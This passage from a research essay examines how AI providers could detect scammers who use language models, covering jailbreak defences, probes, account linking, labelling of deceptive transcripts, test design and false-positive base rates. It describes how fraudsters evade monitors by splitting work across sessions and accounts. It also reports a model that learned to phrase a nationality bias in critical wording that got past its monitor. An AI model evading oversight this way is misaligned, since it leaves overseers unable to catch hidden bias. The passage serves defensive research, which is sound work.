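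TRACE cut the average success rate across seven kinds of multi-turn jailbreak from 74.9% to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for the best rival defence. The model noted signs of manipulation in 4% of jailbreak conversations at the first turn and 85% by the seventh, but almost never in harmless ones. It still answered 93.3% of harmless prompts on sensitive topics, about as many as before the training. These figures can't be compared directly with DeepContext's, which measure how often a monitor notices a jailbreak rather than how often one succeeds.

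TRACE looks for signs such as emotional pressure, rapport-building and gradual escalation in how the user treats the model. Romance baiting involves the same tactics, but they are aimed at the victim, and a fraudster can be brisk and polite with the model while using it to put pressure on the widow. Miah and colleagues' method could in principle apply to messages meant for a third party, if somebody trained a model on suitable examples. That model would also detect rapport-building in nearly every honest dating message, so the result would depend on how well it distinguished innocent messages from fraudulent ones.

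### Work divided among sessions, accounts and people

Even a perfect monitor of single conversations can use only the evidence within each one. The compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied divided each scam among several workers, and the software in the Associated Press investigation used models from several companies. If a worker opens a new session for each greeting, every session contains one turn with a ratio of 1.2, and the monitor has no other ratios to multiply it by.

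*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of ordinary social engineering in which people used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. Asking for a cover letter or help with an interview question is unremarkable on its own, so the provider had to compare requests from many separate conversations to detect the fraud.

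Brown and colleagues measured the effect with questions about biology and cybersecurity, some of which were parts of a larger harmful task. In Llama-3-8B, the activations for these parts mostly overlapped with those for harmless questions, so a probe applied to each part separately would have little to detect. The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a language model judge them together. This raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3.

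The method assumes that the provider can trace each request to the user who sent it. It also produced more false alarms when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic. Courtship scams pose another difficulty because the system scores requests individually to decide which to keep, so forty mildly suspicious greetings from a scammer would not stand out from other users' greetings.

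*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a provider cannot link accounts, no signal computed from the requests alone, including activations, can reveal whether the people behind the accounts are pooling the answers. The same requests could come from one group or from strangers, and the model would compute the same activations in both cases. The earlier example of the hospice volunteer and the fraudster showed the same problem with a single request.

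Sun and colleagues point out that splitting one group's requests across several histories can hide the harm, and that merging strangers' requests can make innocent people look harmful. If a software company sends hundreds of customers' requests through one account, for example, one customer's questions about lonely widowers and another's about investment funds could look like a single scheme.

A provider would need different records for each way of dividing the work:

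| Where the work is divided | Records that could join the parts | Whose data the provider would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on one account | Past conversations, or scores derived from them, under a stable identifier | The user's |
| Several accounts | Payment and registration details, device and network data, repeated instructions | Users', including those who share a device or network |
| Workers behind one software company | An identifier for each worker, supplied by that company | The company's honest customers' too |
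| Models from different providers | Identifiers or leads that the providers exchange | Users' of every provider involved |
| People writing to the same target | The target's name, phone number or messaging handle | The target's |

Providers already act on some account records. OpenAI banned a Cambodian operation's accounts and blocked its new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (2026). To block a registration, a provider needs some way to recognise a returning user before that user has typed anything.

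The signal in the last row of the table is the most useful for detecting romance baiting and the most intrusive. Matching the widow's phone number across accounts could reveal that one worker sends her greetings while another prepares investment documents for her. But the provider would be keeping a record of someone who may never have used its product and could not have agreed to this. It would also have to search honest users' conversations for the names and numbers of their friends.

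A provider could reduce the harm from a leak by deleting the conversations and keeping only a running score for each account. But a wrongly flagged user would then have trouble finding out why, and a reviewer would have no text to check. Requiring identity documents or a payment card would make new accounts harder to obtain, but it would exclude people who have neither or who need to stay anonymous. Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could let someone prove, without giving their name, that they hold only one account, for example. Such credentials would limit how many accounts one person could open, but they would not link accounts held by different members of a team.

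A narrower approach would link records only after other evidence appeared, such as a report from a messaging company or payments shared by several accounts. The provider would then leave most honest users' conversations unlinked. But it would still miss a careful team whose targets never complain, and the widow has no reason to complain in the weeks before anyone mentions the fund.

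## How a monitor for social engineering would have to be tested

A monitor's score can't be interpreted until someone has labelled which test conversations are fraudulent. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers cannot yet label examples with confidence when testing detectors of a model's own deception. A positive example has to show a model trying to cause a false belief, and it is rarely clear from a transcript what a model was trying to do.

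### Why deceptive transcripts are hard to label

A model may mislead out of habit or as part of a plan. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The summaries would read the same whether the model planned to hide the bias or had only picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people.

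Role-play causes a different problem. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a possible breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the documents were secure, but wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, beginning "I snap to attention". The benchmark scores this as dishonest, though an actor who speaks false lines on stage is not lying to the audience. When asked who would probably write such prompts, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer, an answer it seldom gave for prompts from real users.

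A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then struggled to get it to say otherwise. In the MASK role-plays, by contrast, a single request to stop role-playing nearly always brought back its usual identity. The researchers conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer was mistaken rather than deceptive.

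One way around these problems is to label a reply as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intent to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models but warn that every positive example would then contain a written statement of intent. A probe could get a perfect score by detecting that statement, and any deception the model never stated would be labeled honest. They argue that nobody can yet show whether a detector works on strategic deception, though they don't predict that detectors will fail.

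Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, puts a similar doubt in causal terms. Imagine a program that tosses one coin to decide whether it will trade on inside information and another to decide whether it will admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and not admit it, although nothing in the program aims to mislead anyone. The paper lists four conclusions that researchers draw too quickly:

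- that a model's later report of a choice shows it had made the choice earlier
- that an output shows what the model preferred
- that a model which prefers a falsehood does so because the falsehood will mislead
- that a deceptive strategy began with the model, and not with its prompt or training.

Shkolnikov tested all four on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. For the second of the four, each model read an equipment log and answered a yes-or-no question about it. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so they sometimes give an answer they scored lower. In most cases the sampling settings made the false answer impossible. In the rest, about one answer in five was false, and for some of these the model had scored the true answer higher. A researcher who labelled that last group as lies would train a probe on activations that favoured the true answer.

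### What changes when the user is the deceiver

Misuse cases avoid much of this difficulty because nobody has to show that the model wanted to deceive. Shkolnikov holds that when a person uses a model to produce fraudulent text, the deceptive objective belongs to the person, unless the model selects misleading text for its expected effect. The fraud also leaves evidence outside the model, such as a bank transfer, a fund that isn't on any register, or the scammer's own records, so an investigator can establish that the fraudster deceived the widow without a theory of what the model represented.

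That evidence does not show whether the model's help was knowing, so a test set needs two separate labels. The outcome label records whether the user was deceiving the target, based on information from outside the conversation. The context label records whether the text given to the model shows or implies the deception. People can assign the context label by reading that text alone. They should not know the outcome, because anyone told that a conversation was part of a scam will tend to read hints of deception into it. The testers should report how often these readers agree with each other. Neither label records what the model represented internally, which is what the probe is supposed to measure.

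If a model is asked afterwards whether its letter would mislead the widow, its answer is not a label for the activations it computed while writing, because it may work out the answer only when asked. Shkolnikov told both models to choose one of ten options secretly and to reply only "DONE". When later asked which they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten, although every run had been in exactly the same state until then, so no particular choice had existed before the question. The model's answer about the letter could still be useful to a monitor.

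If a real person receives Anna's letters and believes them, the model has helped a scam, whether or not it treated Anna as fiction. But role-play is still a problem for testing, because a probe could learn to detect staging if the test cases look staged. Smith and colleagues suggest asking several models whether each prompt looks like one they would get in real use, and comparing the answers with those for genuine prompts. When they did this, three of the four models rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the genuine ones.

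### Pairs that differ only in purpose

The most informative test cases would come in matched pairs, with nearly the same text on both sides and a different purpose behind it. The honest side would consist of hard negatives like these:

| Text the user asks for | Fraudulent purpose | Honest purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A message recommending a fund | The user invented the fund | The user is an adviser and the fund is real |
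| An urgent appeal to pay for surgery | There is no patient | A charity is raising money for a real patient |
| A swindler's letter to a widow | The user will send it to a widow | It belongs in a novel |
| An email telling staff to reset a password | The user wants the passwords | The employer has ordered a phishing drill |
| A warm reply to someone on a dating app | The user is working through a list of targets | The user is shy |

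Each pair needs a version in which the context reveals the purpose. The request and the reply would match word for word, and only the earlier conversation would differ. Testers would compare the probe's scores on the reply alone, as in the earlier test with the novelist and the fraudster. Some contexts should state the fraud outright. Others should only imply it, for instance through a user who wants the company's name left out because "she might look it up". Honest contexts should also contain words such as "scam" and "fake", as the daughter's warning letter would. Otherwise, a keyword search could pass the test.

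In a second version of each pair, nothing in the conversation would reveal the user's purpose. If the two conversations are identical, any detector that uses only the conversation scores an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Real conversations are never quite identical, so it is still worth collecting such pairs from closed fraud cases and from honest users who consent. A score well above 0.5 on these pairs would mean that the detector had picked up something other than the purpose, such as message length or a non-native writer's grammar, and would wrongly flag honest people who write the same way.

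Testers should never pool pairs whose context reveals the purpose with pairs whose context does not. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and a detector is as good as the evidence allows. It gives revealed frauds a high score, revealed honest cases a low score, and all other cases the same middling score. Pooling compares every fraudulent case with every honest one. In a quarter of these comparisons neither case reveals its purpose, so the scores tie. The detector ranks the rest correctly, so its pooled AUROC is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The best possible detector would therefore look flawed, and testers could not distinguish its result from that of a detector that missed frauds the context had revealed.

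A more exact test keeps the user and the message the same and changes only what the recipient knows. In one of Shkolnikov's experiments, the model played a trading system that had used an inside tip and had to report to a manager called Amy. In one version Amy knew nothing about the trade beyond the report, and in the other she had already seen the tip. Gemma's preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. A test of a scam monitor could address the swindler's letter either to a real widow or to an actress who has read the script. A probe that tracks whether the target is being deceived should score the letter to the actress lower. The test would need careful wording, because Gemma's difference in the trading experiment was 59 points when the question was framed positively and only 8 when it was framed negatively.

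Phishing drills are an awkward hard negative because the people who run them do deceive the recipients. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran one at a university with its security team and data protection office. Their program, designed to work as an attacker's would, searched the web for each person's email address, then had open models turn the results into a profile and write an email to suit it, for about three cents each. A monitor on those models could correctly detect that the emails were meant to mislead but wrongly classify the drill as fraud. A user could say that the employer had approved the drill, but a fraudster could make the same claim. The test set therefore needs pairs of true and false claims of approval. Unless the provider can check the claims against something like a verified customer record,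 those pairs belong with the ones that reveal nothing.

### Held-out scams, languages and models

Researchers usually split each dataset at random, train on one part and test on the rest. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much this can overstate a probe's performance. Fomin trained linear probes to recognise malicious prompts, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails, on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 examples. With random splits, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training on all the others, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

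The errors behind that drop would matter a lot to honest users. One dataset consists of ordinary business emails from Enron. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of them when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had trained on none.

The gap arises partly because a probe can learn which dataset a text came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so identifying the dataset was enough to determine the label. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from the activations with 89% accuracy. This doesn't fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt. Fomin tried seven standard corrections, and none came close to closing it.

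A scam dataset could easily repeat the mistake if its fraudulent messages came from police files and its honest ones from a public chat collection. To avoid this, testers should draw the fraudulent and honest messages in each pair from the same kinds of source and hold out whole categories, for example by training on tax, e-commerce and fake-job scams and testing on romance baiting. They should hold out languages too, because the compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT to write to targets in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. If a language model wrote some of the examples, testers should also hold out its texts in turn. The most realistic test would hold out a scam type and a language together, because a new scam may well appear in a language for which the provider has no confirmed cases.

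Holding out a model works differently, because a probe can be used only on the model whose activations it was trained on. A developer has to retrain the probe for each new model, so the test should check whether a training recipe chosen on older models still works without further tuning. Fomin's results give little confidence that it would. On one held-out set of attacks against AI agents, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% and the probe on the small Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

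Tests must also include users who try to avoid detection.

### A text monitor as the baseline

A model computes its activations from the transcript, so a good probe score does not show that reading the activations was necessary. A test would have to compare the probe with a strong text monitor that reads the same transcript, including any reasoning the model wrote.

Fomin's comparison shows how much the result can depend on the baseline. At similar false positive rates, between 3% and 4%, the probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and Llama Guard caught 28.9%. Llama Guard did better on plainly harmful requests, which it is built to catch, detecting 97.4% to the probe's 64.7%. Fomin also prompted Llama-3.1-8B, the model that supplied the activations, to judge the text directly. Across four prompts, it caught between 11% and 93% of the instructions hidden in data, with false positive rates from 1.4%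 to 18.9%. At the same false positive rate as the best usable prompt, the probe caught 68% and the prompted model 46%. That is a real advantage over an eight-billion-parameter judge, but a provider could use a much larger one for the cases that matter.

A fair test would give the probe and the text monitor the same labelled examples, and the testers would tune the monitor's prompt as carefully as the probe, on data kept apart from the test. They would then measure how many more cases the two catch together than the text monitor catches alone, at the same false positive rate. Suppose the text monitor catches 800 of 1,000 fraudulent conversations at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Adding the probe's flags can only raise the number caught, but it also adds false alarms, so the testers have to reset the thresholds until the combined rate is 0.1% again. If the pair then catches 830, the probe has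 added 30 cases. If it catches 800, the probe may still be worth having, but only to save computation.

A further control would be to compare a probe on the model that wrote the scam drafts with a probe on a small open model that reads the same text. Fomin suggests the second method for people without access to a commercial model's activations. If the small model's probe did as well, the signal would be something that any model represents when it reads the conversation. The probe would still be useful to an operator, but the result would count against the idea that it detects the writing model knowingly helping.

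### What steering tests would add

A probe could pass all these tests even if the model did not use the direction the probe reads. To check whether the model uses it, testers could add the direction to the activations while the model answers the honest request in a pair, and see whether the model begins to warn the user, refuse, or say that the recipient would be misled. They could also remove the direction while the model answers the fraudulent request, and see whether such warnings disappear. Adding random directions of the same length would show how much any change of that size disturbs the model.

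A positive result would give some reason to expect the signal to survive attempts to evade it. If the model uses the direction to represent who is being misled, a fraudster who rewords the request until the score drops may also weaken that representation and get worse messages. If the direction only follows the wording, the fraudster can lower the score without making the messages worse. This is a reason to run the experiment, which nobody appears to have run on scams.

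A negative result would be harder to interpret, because removing one direction may change little even if the model normally uses it. The model may have other routes that serve the same function. Fomin found similar redundancy in a classifier's input. Deleting 14 unreliable sparse-autoencoder features changed the classifier's AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Steering also can't replace the detection tests, since the best detector in Bajwa and Poesio's experiments supplied the weaker steering direction.

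### Tests on people

None of this shows whether the messages would work on anyone, and an operator needs some idea of how effective they are to judge how much harm a flag could prevent. Only studies with people can measure that effectiveness, and more realistic studies are harder to justify.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) used a safe design in *Engineered Persuasion*. They told 180 working adults in the US that they would see simulated phishing emails, then had GPT-4o write the emails from details the participants had supplied. Each of four levels added information, from the name of the workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. The odds that a participant said they would open the link rose by 28% per level. But the participants knew the emails were fake and had no link to click. The researchers rejected a field experiment because it would have sent deceptive messages naming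 real colleagues into real workplaces.

Studies that record actual clicks report very different click rates. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report that 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated personalised emails, the same as for emails by human experts, against 12% in a control group. The study had 101 participants in four groups, so each figure rests on about 25 people if the groups were equal in size. In the university drill of about 7,700 people, Czybik and colleagues found click rates of 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails personalised by a model and 24.2% for emails personalised by hand. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, adds that the participants knew they were in a study and had all had security training, so the effect on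 unprepared people may be larger. It gives the gain from personalisation as a factor of 2.4, whereas the paper gives 2.74.

The Google DeepMind studies by Akbulut and colleagues put a little of the participants' own money at stake. After talking to the model, people could give up part of a bonus to donate to a cause or invest in a fund. They learned only in the debriefing that the charity and the fund were invented. The model had the most effect on financial choices and the least on health. Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, which is another reason to hold out countries as well as topics. The researchers consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so small losses have to substitute for large ones. They also did not test the use of a model to write manipulative text that someone else sends, which is the usual arrangement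 in a scam compound. In the company's summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it, and says the company is still exploring the ethics of higher-stakes tests.

The week-long friendship study by Gressel and colleagues came closest to romance baiting. The ethics board allowed the deception because the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging and because no study without deception could have answered the question. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress, banned links and calls, had staff read the chats twice a day, set rules for stopping, and let participants delete their data after the debriefing. They say real scammers look for people who are lonely and eager to connect. A responsible study has to protect or exclude many of those people, so its compliance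 rates cannot show how often a scammer's targets would comply.

Transcripts in which someone really lost their savings can come only from closed cases, with the victim's consent, so a test set built from them will include too few frauds that went unnoticed or unreported.

### Base rates, and what a flag justifies

Even a monitor that did well in all these tests would meet far more honest users than fraudsters. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, one in 10,000 is fraudulent, and the monitor catches 90% of those. If p is the share of conversations that are fraudulent, then

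share of flags that are correct = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The monitor catches 900 of the 1,000 frauds, and the rest depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Honest conversations flagged | Flags that are correct | Honest conversations flagged per fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 0.9% | 111 |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 8% | 11 |
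| 0.01% | 1,000 | 47% | 1.1 |

All these numbers are assumptions, but the pattern holds for any rare offence. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, catching every fraud instead of 90% would raise the share of correct flags only from 8.3% to 9.1%. If half the frauds involve conversations that reveal nothing, and the monitor catches 90% of the rest, the share falls from 8.3% to 4.3%.

The average false positive rate can also hide much higher rates for some kinds of honest conversation. Suppose 2% of conversations are honest dating messages, sales letters and appeals for money, and the monitor flags 20% of those but only 0.1% of everything else. That 2% would account for 40,000 of the roughly 50,000 false flags, and fewer than 2% of all flags would be correct. A test on ordinary chat alone would miss this almost entirely. The test also has to be large, because even with no false alarms, it takes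 about 30,000 harmless conversations to show with 95% confidence that the true false positive rate is below 0.01%.

The last column of the table determines what an operator may reasonably do with a flag. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an action makes sense only if stopping one fraud is worth more than the harm of taking the same action against 11 honest users. Passing the conversation to a more expensive monitor, as in the cascades described earlier, easily meets that condition. Checking the account's payment and registration records probably does too. Human review is more doubtful, because at five minutes each, 10,899 flags would take about 900 hours, most of it spent reading the private letters of people who had done nothing wrong. Suspending the account or reporting the user to the police would need independent evidence, such as a complaint passed on by a messaging company. Smith and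 colleagues argue more generally that taking action with serious consequences based on a detector's output requires prior evidence that the detector works, especially when nothing in the visible behaviour confirms the output.

Heavy users would also be penalized under a rule that acted on any single flag. Someone who has 500 honest conversations in a year, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has a 39% chance of at least one flag if the errors are independent. Requiring several flags on the same account before acting would protect that person. It would do little for a professional fundraiser, because the fundraiser's letters resemble one another and a monitor that flags one will probably flag the next.
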